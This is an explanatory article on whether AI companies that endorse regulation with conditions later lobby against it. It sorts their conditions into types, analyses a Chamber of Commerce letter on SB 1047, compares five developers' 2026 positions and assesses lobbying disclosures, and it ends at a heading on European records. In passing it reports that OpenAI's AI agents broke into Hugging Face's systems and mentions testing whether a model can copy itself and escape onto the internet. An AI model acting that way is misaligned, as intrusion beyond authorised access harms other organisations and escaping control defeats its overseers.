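# Do companies that endorse AI regulation with conditions later lobby against it?

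## What a conditional endorsement is, and what it would mean for one to predict lobbying

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have for several years asked governments to regulate it, usually on conditions. The best-known request came on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He would also set safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release (for example, whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet), and require audits by independent experts.

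When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what kind of licensing he had in mind, Altman answered that he wanted it for far more powerful systems, which might take a long time to arrive, and not for what the models of 2023 could do. His written request, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was looser still. He asked the government to "consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements above a capability threshold, under rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

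OpenAI's requests have changed more than once since then. Fortune (2025) described Altman's next Senate appearance, in May 2025, as "worlds away" from the first. He now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June 2026 that he was urging lawmakers to reject pre-release approval of models and instead pay for testing by the Commerce Department. Three months later, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company again wanted binding rules, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" before deployment.

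That last request was one of several appeals in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and a number of AI company employees had publicly warned of catastrophe. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the replies over the next nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Amodei also pointed out that some coordination between companies would require an antitrust exemption, which only the government can give (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). But President Trump dismissed efforts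 to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that even narrow attempts at regulation had failed in Congress.

Critics disagree about what companies that make statements like these will do when a legislature takes up an actual bill. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, wrote that AI's industrialists want regulation "until someone tries to regulate them". In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that a failure to do so would expose their appeals as a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Lovely's charge implies that companies will fight the bills, while Sacks's implies that they will welcome at least some of them. Checking either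 prediction against the record requires defining some terms first.

### Endorsements, voluntary commitments and formal positions

A conditional endorsement is a company's public statement that it supports regulation, or a particular bill, if some condition is met. The condition may concern which government acts, what the rules contain, whom they cover, how penalties work, or when they start. Christina Montgomery of IBM gave a clear example at the 2023 hearing when she supported regulating particular uses of AI but not the underlying technology. Altman's "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" is also a conditional endorsement, but it is much less useful because nobody can say in advance which bills would meet its condition.

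What a company endorses matters as much as the conditions it attaches. In September 2026, OpenAI appealed to Congress for national rules in general. That same month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, a top OpenAI executive endorsed a specific plan for outside reviews of AI companies' technology. It is easier to hold a company to its endorsement of a specific plan, because the plan has a text. Musk expressed agreement with an essay in three words, which commits him to very little.

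A voluntary commitment is a promise about the company's own behaviour, whereas an endorsement concerns what the state should do. The two often appear together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan and immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The same passage endorsed regulation by calling on governments to require this of other frontier companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) separated endorsement from commitment, with one heading for five principles that legislation should follow and another for what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

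Confusing a company's promises about its own conduct with support for legislation leads to mistakes, because a company can keep every such promise and still oppose every bill. It can even argue that the promises make a bill unnecessary. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that it provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as sufficient. Signing it is therefore poor evidence of what a company thinks about legislation, and so is Altman's assurance, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

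A formal position is narrower than either. It is a company's registered stance on one numbered bill, and California has an unusually developed vocabulary for it. Organisations there can support a bill or oppose it outright, and they can also choose one of two labels in between:

- "Support if amended" means that the organisation does not back the present text but offers to back it if the author makes certain changes.
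- "Oppose unless amended" means that the organisation is against the present text and offers to drop its opposition if the author makes certain changes.

The offers differ, since a bill's author who satisfies an "oppose unless amended" letter may get only silence in return. Lobby groups take these labels seriously enough to record them separately. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Final Status Report on Major Legislation for Business* (2025) lists "Oppose" for a bill imposing new air-quality mandates and "Oppose Unless Amended" for one that would have air districts publish maps of the facilities they permit.

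Organisations deliver these positions in letters or in person. In a hearing transcribed by the news organisation CalMatters, the committee chair, Thomas Umberg, explains that two main witnesses for each side speak for two minutes each, and then everyone else gives a name, an affiliation and a position. A position can also leave out what a company prefers. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, but would rather have a national law.

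### What counts as lobbying

Lobbying means contacting legislators, their staff or other officials to persuade them to propose, support, oppose or change a law. By that definition, a letter of support and a letter asking for amendments are both lobbying. "Lobbying against" a bill is narrower and means trying to defeat it, delay it, or remove the duties that give it force.

A company can do this in several ways. It can act in its own name, as OpenAI did when it told SB 1047's author that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks. It can also act through a trade association, which lobbies on behalf of many member companies. TechNet, for example, opposed SB 1047, and Lovely points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all members. TechNet's opposition differed from Anthropic's stated position, since Anthropic had sent its own "support if amended" letter, but anyone who read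 only that letter would have missed that a group Anthropic belonged to opposed the bill. Finally, a company or its executives can spend money on elections, often through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it operates independently of candidates. Election spending is the hardest of these activities to compare with an earlier statement because it isn't tied to a particular bill.

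### The laws and bills

A handful of measures come up repeatedly, and most concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers all of them except Illinois SB 3444.

- The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Alongside its rules for particular uses, it places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.
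- California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of very expensive models to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California's SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor, became law in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is a written plan for testing models and limiting catastrophic risk.
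- New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), signed in December 2025, has a similar core and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.
- Illinois SB 315, which the state had approved by mid-2026, adds a compulsory third-party audit, a check by an outside body.
- Illinois SB 3444 is a separate bill on when frontier developers are liable for catastrophic harm.
- The Massachusetts proposal, S. 2630, resembles SB 53. Developers would have to disclose whether they use outside auditors, but would not have to use them.

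Congress had passed no counterpart by mid-2026, though the White House wanted a light federal law that would override, or preempt, state laws.

None of the state measures creates the licensing agency that Altman asked for in 2023. CSIS also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. This complicates comparisons over time, because a company that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and accepted SB 53 in 2025 may have changed its mind, or may have kept the same view and found the later bill closer to it.

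### Three meanings of "predict"

In the simplest sense, a statement predicts lobbying if an observer can use it to tell in advance whether the company will support or oppose a given bill. Most people have this sense in mind when they call a company hypocritical or sincere. The test is hard for a vague statement to pass, because a company can support "regulation" and still oppose almost any particular bill.

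A statement may also predict which amendments the company will ask for, and it can do this well even when it doesn't predict the company's final position. Someone who heard IBM say in May 2023 that rules should govern uses of AI rather than the technology itself could reasonably have expected IBM to seek changes to any bill that put duties on models themselves. But they could have inferred little from the statement about whether IBM would oppose such a bill if its author refused those changes.

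The hardest test is whether an endorsement helps predict lobbying beyond the base rate, which is how often companies oppose such bills regardless of what they said beforehand. Suppose ten developers face a bill and eight oppose it, including four of the five that had endorsed regulation. The opposition rate is 80 per cent both among endorsers and in the whole group, so knowing that a developer had endorsed regulation would not help predict its position, even though most endorsers opposed the bill. Now suppose only two of the five endorsers opposed the bill, along with four of the other five. The rate is then 40 per cent among endorsers and 60 per cent overall, so an endorsement would be a reason to expect somewhat less opposition. In probability notation, the test compares P(opposes | endorsed) with P(opposes).

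This comparison is difficult for AI companies because the leaders of most large developers have endorsed regulation in some form, leaving hardly any non-endorsers. If every company has endorsed regulation, the rate of opposition among endorsers is necessarily the same as the rate among all companies. Researchers can still compare companies that attached different conditions, to see whether some kinds of condition go with opposition more often than others.

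Under any of these meanings, the statement has to come before the lobbying it predicts. Altman's appeal of September 2026 cannot predict what OpenAI did about SB 1047 two years earlier. A reason that a company gives while it is already opposing a bill doesn't count as a forecast of that opposition either. This rules out using OpenAI's August 2024 argument that the federal government, "not" the states, should regulate serious AI risks to predict its opposition to SB 1047, although the argument is a fair predictor for the state bills that followed. Altman's three written recommendations of 2023 were addressed to the US government, but they did not say that states should stay out. A "support if amended" letter is itself a piece of lobbying, but it can predict what the company does after the bill's author has made some of the changes.

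Bills also change as they move through the legislature. Legislators added an outside-audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. A company could have consistently opposed one version and backed the next, so a fair comparison uses the company's most recent statement before it lobbied and the version of the bill it lobbied on.

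A company can also ask for amendments without contradicting its endorsement. If it said it would support a law on condition that penalties follow actual harm, it is consistent in asking a bill's author to remove penalties that apply earlier. Objections to the condition, including that it would make the bill ineffective, are criticisms of the original statement. A company contradicts itself when it opposes a bill that already meets its stated condition, adds new conditions once the author has met the old ones, or asks for the removal of something it had publicly requested. For example, OpenAI would contradict itself if it asked, after May 2023, for a requirement for independent audits to be removed.

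## Sorting the conditions by what would satisfy them

Checking whether a company kept to its conditions requires a list of them, which companies rarely provide. The person sorting the conditions (the coder) therefore starts by rewriting each condition in the company's statement as a sentence beginning "The company supports regulation only if ...". The coder can leave out anything that doesn't fit this form, such as arguments about the benefits of AI. The coder then assigns each sentence to one of six types: venue, content, scope, enforcement, uniformity or timing. The type shows what the company could oppose without contradicting itself, and what a lawmaker would have to do to win its support.

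### The six types

A venue condition limits support to rules made by one level of government. OpenAI's objection to SB 1047, that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government, is typical. Only a federal law would have met this condition, so the company remained free to oppose any state bill on those risks, however mild. Many companies prefer federal rules without making them a condition of support. Anthropic explained in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that it had long advocated a federal framework and had endorsed California's SB 53 anyway. A coder should record a venue condition only where the company withholds support from rules made by other levels of government.

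Content conditions concern what a law must include or leave out. Anthropic's list of amendments to SB 1047 contained several. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a 2026 Google white paper, backs annual audits of frontier developers with three protections for the audited company: auditors would work from a standard set of documents, the company could respond to their findings before the report was final, and the report would go confidentially to the regulator. Google could therefore oppose a bill that made audit reports public and still truthfully say that it supports audits. A legislature could meet the condition by writing the protections into the bill.

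Scope conditions concern which companies, models or uses the rules cover. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out one for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted frontier safety requirements to apply to the "handful" of well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, not to startups or small developers. If a bill covered smaller firms, OpenAI could oppose it, and the bill's author could respond by adding a threshold to exempt them.

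Lehane gave no figure for the threshold, but Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) does. Its rules would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Google suggests starting with a threshold ten times as high, 10²⁶ operations, until experts can define a frontier model by what it can do.

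A scope condition can also exclude types of harm. Google wants new institutions for frontier models. For everyday applications such as chatbots, it would mostly adapt existing law, with some new federal duties on matters such as child safety. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division helps Google define what counts as an AI problem. Even so, opposing a bill that created a new regulator for chatbots would be consistent with Google's stated position.

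An enforcement condition restricts how the state can punish or stop a developer. In 2024 Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to give California less power to act before any harm had occurred. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic accepts that governments need some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, but asks for safeguards against overreach. Lawmakers could make the agency sue for each remedy, or let it act only on four listed violations, which include hiring an evaluator with a conflict of interest. Anthropic could oppose a bill that let officials ban models at their discretion, and a drafter could address that objection with a closed list of violations and a right to go to court. But Anthropic presents the safeguards as options that lawmakers can combine, so it is unclear how many a bill would need.

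Under a uniformity condition, a company's support depends on how closely a bill resembles laws elsewhere. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, urged states to pass laws that "mirror one another" and warned against "policy creep". OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". The condition lets the company oppose a duty only because no other state has imposed it. A bill's author can meet the condition by copying a law from elsewhere, if there is one. California could not have done so in 2024, because the country's first safety requirements for frontier developers came a year later, in SB 53.

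Finally, a timing condition postpones support until something has happened. Google wants auditors to check at first only whether a company followed its own published procedures, and to examine the models themselves once a regulator has adopted technical benchmarks. Until then, Google could oppose a bill that requires audits of the models. A legislature could satisfy the condition by making that requirement start when the benchmarks are ready.

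Timing conditions can expire. In July 2025, Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods went out of date within months, according to Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025). By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments should do more.

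### Could the lawmaker meet the condition by redrafting?

The main test is whether the lawmaker the company is addressing could satisfy the condition by amending the bill. The simplest way to apply it is to try to write the amendment. The condition is satisfiable if the coder can draft a clause that the legislature has the power to enact and that would be enough, according to the company's own words.

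A list of amendments easily passes this test, because lawmakers can write them into the bill. The condition "Congress should do this" fails when a company says it to a state legislature, because no wording can turn a state bill into a federal law, but it passes when the company says it to a committee of Congress. The coder therefore has to record the audience along with the condition.

"It is too early" also fails if the company says no more than that. A state legislature can delay a law's starting date or tie it to an event, but it needs to know which date or event the company wants. Anthropic, for example, would give developers six months from a law's enactment to start using an independent evaluator, and a drafter could copy that into a bill. If a company says only that the science is immature, the drafter has no date or event to write into the bill, and the company can make the same objection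 the following year.

Some conditions are too vague for a coder to tell whether a regulation satisfies them. In July 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, advised the US government not to be "heavy-handed" but to have "enough of a touch" to do what was needed (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). Anthropic similarly warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", but it also describes safeguards that would help. Where a company offers no such explanation, the coder should mark the condition as undetermined. Altman's request for regulation that "does not slow us down" is also undetermined.

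A condition that can be satisfied may still be unreasonable. If a company asked a bill's author to delete every duty in the bill, the author could comply, but the bill would then regulate almost nothing. It therefore helps to record both whether a condition can be satisfied and what the bill would lose if it were.

The test is useful because lawmakers can check whether a company means what it says about a satisfiable condition by meeting the condition and seeing whether the company changes its position. If the condition is unsatisfiable, the company can endorse regulation for years without having to support a bill.

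### A worked example: the Chamber of Commerce on SB 1047

On 22 August 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a national business lobby, wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047. It told him that there was "an important and appropriate role" for government regulation of AI, and it urged him to veto the bill if the legislature passed it. The Chamber is not an AI developer, and its letter does not show what any particular developer thought. But it is short and contains several common conditions, which a coder could sort as follows:

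- The Chamber calls the bill's requirements "premature". This is a timing condition, and it fails because the Chamber does not say what would have to happen before such a bill was timely.
- It says that the bill would "duplicate the federal efforts". This is a venue condition. The Chamber doesn't identify a federal law that California could have built on, so the only way for the state to avoid duplication was to leave the subject alone. The condition fails.
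- It fears a "patchwork of regulations". This is a uniformity condition, and it fails because the Chamber doesn't point to a law for California to match.
- It shares the concern of two members of Congress about the bill's "vast scope", and worries that developers of open-source AI could not comply. These are scope conditions, and redrafting could have addressed them, for example through an exemption for open models. But the Chamber neither proposes an exemption nor offers to drop its opposition in return for one. The conditions are undetermined.

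The rest of the letter is argument. For instance, the Chamber cites an estimate that generative AI will add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the economy, and its own finding that nearly a third of small businesses in California already use AI. Those figures may be good reasons for caution, but they aren't conditions a legislator could meet by amending the bill.

The Chamber's position on SB 1047 is "oppose" rather than "oppose unless amended", because it wrote to the governor asking for a veto, and the governor can sign or veto a bill but can't rewrite it. The Chamber does say twice that it objects to the bill "as drafted", which could suggest that it would accept a different draft, and the legislature still had time to amend the bill.

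So the Chamber's acceptance of regulation in principle gave California's legislators no way to win its support. Because the Chamber was already opposing SB 1047 when it wrote its letter, the letter can only help predict its position on later bills. Taken at face value, its venue condition suggests that the Chamber would also oppose other state bills on frontier AI, almost regardless of their content.

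### What five developers were asking for in late 2026

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the policy statements of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta in early November. Their chart is a helpful starting point, but sorting the conditions depends on exact wording, and the companies' own documents sometimes differ from the chart. For instance, the chart expands FARO, the body that Google proposes, as "Federal AI Regulation Organization". Google calls it a "frontier AI regulatory organization", a private body that the industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. The chart also lists OpenAI's statements of June and July as sources but omits Lehane's September essay, in which OpenAI endorsed four more Californian bills.

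Microsoft's position is hard to date. Its main policy document is still *Governing AI* (2023), published nine days after Altman's first Senate testimony. Pielemeier and colleagues summarise Microsoft's position as support for a new regulator that would license highly capable models and the data centres that train them. That May, Smith said that licensing should ensure "the agency is informed of the testing" before a company deploys such a model, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*. In Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his Senate testimony that September, he backed Senators Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

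Smith has since updated this position in interviews. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, reported that in October 2026 Smith proposed an emergency brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, a legal duty to tell victims when AI agents break into their systems, and approval of frontier models by government evaluators before release. An interview gives a coder less detail than a policy paper, because Smith did not have to specify who would be covered or what would happen to a model that failed. But it is better evidence of Microsoft's current view than a document from 2023.

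Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's position in an August 2026 essay. He argued that any policy that slowed American model releases "even by a month" could put US leadership at risk, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. He also wanted the government to learn of new capabilities in advance and have the resources to protect critical systems, according to Social Media Today. To make this possible, AI companies would give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reported that he considered government policy necessary, so the essay barely qualifies as a conditional endorsement. Its condition concerns the law's content, which must not delay releases. A legislature could satisfy that condition only by giving up any review that delays a model's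 release.

The table also includes OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, which gives the main federal role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

| Company and date of statements | Review before release | Audits | State and federal law | Condition types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Government can block or deter release of dangerous models | Compulsory, with a published review by an independent evaluator | States keep full authority unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | Scope, content, enforcement |
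| OpenAI, June to September 2026 | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models; no stated power to block them | Compulsory; prefers federal rules for technical assessments but accepts state ones meanwhile | States align with one another now; a comprehensive federal law later overrides them on the same risks | Uniformity, scope, content; venue for some national security matters |
| Google, June 2026 | Developers attest to FARO that they followed their own safety frameworks | Annual and confidential; procedures first, models later | Federal government leads on national security; no explicit position on preemption | Content, scope, timing; venue as a preference |
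| Microsoft, 2023, and Constantin, October 2026 | Licensing (2023); approval by government evaluators (2026) | Outside testing as part of licensing (2023) | A new US agency (2023); global rules led by the UK (2026); no stated position on state laws | Scope; otherwise undetermined |
| Meta, August 2026, in Pielemeier and colleagues | Opposes delays; government gets access during training | None mentioned | Cooperation with the US government; no stated position on state laws | Content |

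Four of the five companies support some kind of outside check, but they differ on what it should involve. Anthropic wants evaluators to publish their reviews and to be largely free to air concerns about the developer. Google wants audit reports to stay confidential. A bill that required public reports would therefore satisfy Anthropic on this point, but Google could object to it without contradicting its stated position.

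Google's statements also differ on whether audits would be compulsory. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, describes them as "voluntary". According to the white paper itself, developers "could" hire auditors for now, and a regulator could require deeper audits later. The cautious coding is that Google supports voluntary audits now and is open to compulsory ones in future. Google would therefore not be contradicting itself if it opposed a bill in 2026 that made audits compulsory immediately.

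Sources also differ on whether OpenAI would give CAISI the power to block a release. Tech Jack Solutions reported that OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules would deny CAISI that power, whereas Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI had not addressed the matter. The Tech Jack Solutions account calls for some caution because it gets CAISI's full name wrong. OpenAI's agenda includes compulsory evaluations but does not specify what follows from a bad result. The mandatory evaluation "gate" that Lehane wrote about in September was a check that OpenAI had voluntarily imposed on its own model, Astra, before using it more widely inside the company. The safest entry is therefore "No stated power to block".

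Anthropic and OpenAI also attach conditions to preemption that Congress could satisfy. Anthropic sets a fairly high bar, since the federal law would have to match or exceed the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework and override state law only on the functions that law covers. OpenAI asks for a "comprehensive" federal framework to be "in place", which leaves more room for argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the testing methods and qualified auditors OpenAI's plan relies on do not yet exist, so Congress could override state laws well before the federal replacement worked. OpenAI has not made clear whether a framework that existed only in statute would count as "in place".

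A trade association's conditions need a separate entry. In July 2026 the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), which lists Microsoft and OpenAI as members, asked a Senate committee for a single national AI standard that would preempt a "patchwork" of state laws. The request is evidence of what the association was seeking, but the table should not attribute it to Smith or Lehane. Lehane's position was more favourable to state laws.

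### When two readers disagree

Two fair readers can classify the same words differently. OpenAI's agenda praises state laws that "help establish harmonized standards" and prepare the way for a federal framework. One reader might call this a uniformity condition because OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws, while another might call it a venue condition because those laws are supposed to lead to a federal one that replaces them.

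In such cases, the coder should ask whether the legislature could satisfy the company by copying an existing law. If so, the condition is one of uniformity. If only action by another government would satisfy the company, the condition is one of venue. Where the wording supports both readings, the coder should record both and compare the company's conduct with each. If the company looks consistent under one reading and inconsistent under the other, the case is uncertain and shouldn't count as a contradiction.

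Ideally, two people should code the statements separately, before either looks at the lobbying record. If they settled such cases by looking at what OpenAI did next, and concluded that it had meant venue all along, the statement would appear to predict the conduct only because they had used the conduct to interpret it.

Under this rule, "harmonized" in OpenAI's agenda is a uniformity condition, because OpenAI named laws in California, New York and Illinois that other states could follow and did not tell them to wait for Congress. In July, however, Lehane added that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which is a venue condition for bills that would have them do so. In September he repeated that OpenAI preferred federal rules on technical assessments, but he endorsed SB 813, a Californian bill on designating independent organisations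 to assess AI risks, because Congress had not acted. The venue condition had become a preference, at least for technical assessments.

The uniformity condition is unclear on outside audits, because only one of the three model laws, Illinois's, requires them. But in his July essay, Lehane listed independent audits among the elements every state should adopt, along with published safety frameworks and incident reporting. A bill with those elements and little else would meet OpenAI's condition. A bill that went further is harder to code, because Lehane warned against adding to the list in July but wrote in September that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". OpenAI could cite the first statement to oppose such a bill and the second to support it, so the coder should mark the condition as undetermined for such bills.

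## Finding out what the company did: disclosures, letters and their gaps

After sorting a company's conditions, the coder needs to record what position the company took on each bill, when, on which version of the text, and whether it acted in its own name or through someone else. No public source supplies all of this. The best evidence is a signed letter about a numbered bill, and the next best is a position registered with a legislature. A journalist's account of a private conversation can fill a gap, although the company may dispute it. Lobbying spending gets the most press coverage but is the weakest evidence, because companies spend money to support bills as well as to oppose them.

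Much lobbying happens in conversations that leave no public record, so if the coder finds nothing, the entry should be "unknown". The entry should be "neutral" only if the company said it was neutral.

### Federal lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the US federal government to file quarterly public reports, known as LD-2s. A company with its own lobbyists files one, and each outside firm it hires files another. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* form has one line for a lobbying firm's income and another for an organisation's own expenses. Filers also name their lobbyists, describe the issues they worked on, and list the chambers of Congress and the agencies they contacted, but the form has no field for support or opposition.

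*Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, examines a lobbying report that an outside firm, West Front Strategies, filed on Microsoft's behalf for the last quarter of 2024. The report discloses a fee of $60,000 and is quite informative about who lobbied for Microsoft. It names three lobbyists, all trained as lawyers. One had worked for Democrats in Congress, one had spent eight years with the Republican leader Mitch McConnell, and one had spent five years at the Justice Department.

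The disclosure is much less informative about what the lobbyists wanted. They listed AI in a single entry with cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Two other entries covered antitrust policy and a pair of patent bills.

A coder could not build much of a record from this report. West Front gave the numbers of the patent bills, S. 2220 and S. 2140, but did not connect its AI work to any bill. It did not say which members of Congress or staff it had spoken to, or how much time it had spent on AI that quarter. The coder also can't work out how much of the $60,000 was for AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) notes that lobbying firms do not have to divide their income by issue.

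Reports from other quarters don't help much. ProPublica's copy of West Front's report for the first quarter of 2024 shows the same fee and almost the same words about AI. By the end of the year, the only change to that entry was that a reference to reforming a surveillance law had been removed. West Front was also a small part of Microsoft's lobbying, which cost $2.3 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

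Microsoft had publicly backed a licensing regime for advanced AI in 2023. West Front could have filed the same lobbying report for Microsoft whether it spent the quarter urging senators to pass such a regime or to drop it. A coder should therefore use the report only as evidence that Microsoft paid for lobbying on AI.

Some filers name specific bills in their reports. In early 2024, for example, West Front named three on children's privacy and online safety. When a filer names a bill, the coder can record that the company lobbied on it that quarter, then look for a letter or statement that gives the company's position.

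### The scale of federal lobbying

Counts of AI lobbying depend heavily on how researchers search disclosure reports. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), published in February 2026 by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025. That was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022.

Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House of Representatives' lobbying data for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, variations on those words, and a few other terms such as "facial recognition". About 90 per cent of the lobbyists they found for 2025 had specifically mentioned AI. They acknowledge that such a search misses people who used vaguer language. Someone who reported lobbying on "energy infrastructure", for instance, may have been working on data centres.

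The count also gives a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on hospital funding the same weight as one who worked only on AI. The clients include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, so the total is a poor measure of lobbying by frontier developers. Search terms can also mislead on narrower subjects. When cainhillier searched for lobbying on federal preemption of state AI laws, nearly all the results were irrelevant, and the earlier ones mostly concerned financial institutions. Searching for "safety" was also difficult because companies use the word for both protecting children online and controlling advanced AI.

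Company spending on lobbying is easier to look up. According to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI $1.2 million, the chipmaker Nvidia $1.25 million and Meta $5.99 million. Anthropic's spending had more than doubled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, put the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia that quarter at about $7.5 million.

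These figures can't be combined into one series. POGO calculated that the three companies' spending had risen 23 per cent since the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. Stan's figures for the same companies add up to $4.42 million, possibly because the two sources counted payments to outside firms differently. Comparing Stan's second-quarter total with POGO's third-quarter total would show a rise of 70 per cent instead of 23. A trend should come from one source that used the same method throughout.

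News summaries of what the companies lobbied on also vary. Stan wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. For Anthropic in the same quarter, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Both can be right, since companies report many issues at once, but of the two only the Axios article mentions safety standards, so a coder should read the filing itself.

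People still infer companies' positions from lobbying totals. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", referring to campaign donations as well as lobbying. The lobbying totals can't support his claim, because they include spending by Anthropic and OpenAI, which both publicly asked for binding federal rules in 2026. The totals also don't show that either company spent its money promoting those rules. POGO noted that the companies' stances vary and that some favour more oversight.

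### State registers and committee analyses

California's records are more useful here than federal ones because they connect companies to bills. Companies that employ lobbyists in the state file quarterly reports with the Secretary of State, listing their payments and the bills they lobbied on. They don't have to report whether they supported or opposed each bill, but their positions are usually in the analysis that committee staff write before the bill's hearing. The analysis ends with a list of supporters and opponents, often including those who want amendments.

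Each list covers only the letters staff had received when they compiled it, and some of those letters may concern an earlier version of the bill. A company that writes late, as OpenAI did on SB 1047 in August 2024, will be missing from the analyses for earlier hearings. Letters asking the governor to sign or veto a bill arrive after the committees have finished, so the coder often depends on the sender to publish them. The best practice is to collect the analysis for every hearing, note when a company appears, disappears or changes category, and then find the letters themselves, because a list entry shows that a company wanted amendments but not which ones.

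Other lobbying registers show that Congress could require more detail. The State of Wisconsin's *Microsoft Corporation* page lists the company's lobbying interests bill by bill. One entry, for a consumer data protection bill in May 2025, records that Microsoft had not yet contacted anyone about it but intended to. In Ireland, Lobbying.ie's *Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd* return gives the number of meetings as a range (two to five) and identifies the officials lobbied. But it describes the purpose in general terms, as discussing a Microsoft paper and raising awareness of Ireland's "unique digital and AI opportunity", so knowing who attended doesn't help much.

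### European records and freedom-of-information requests

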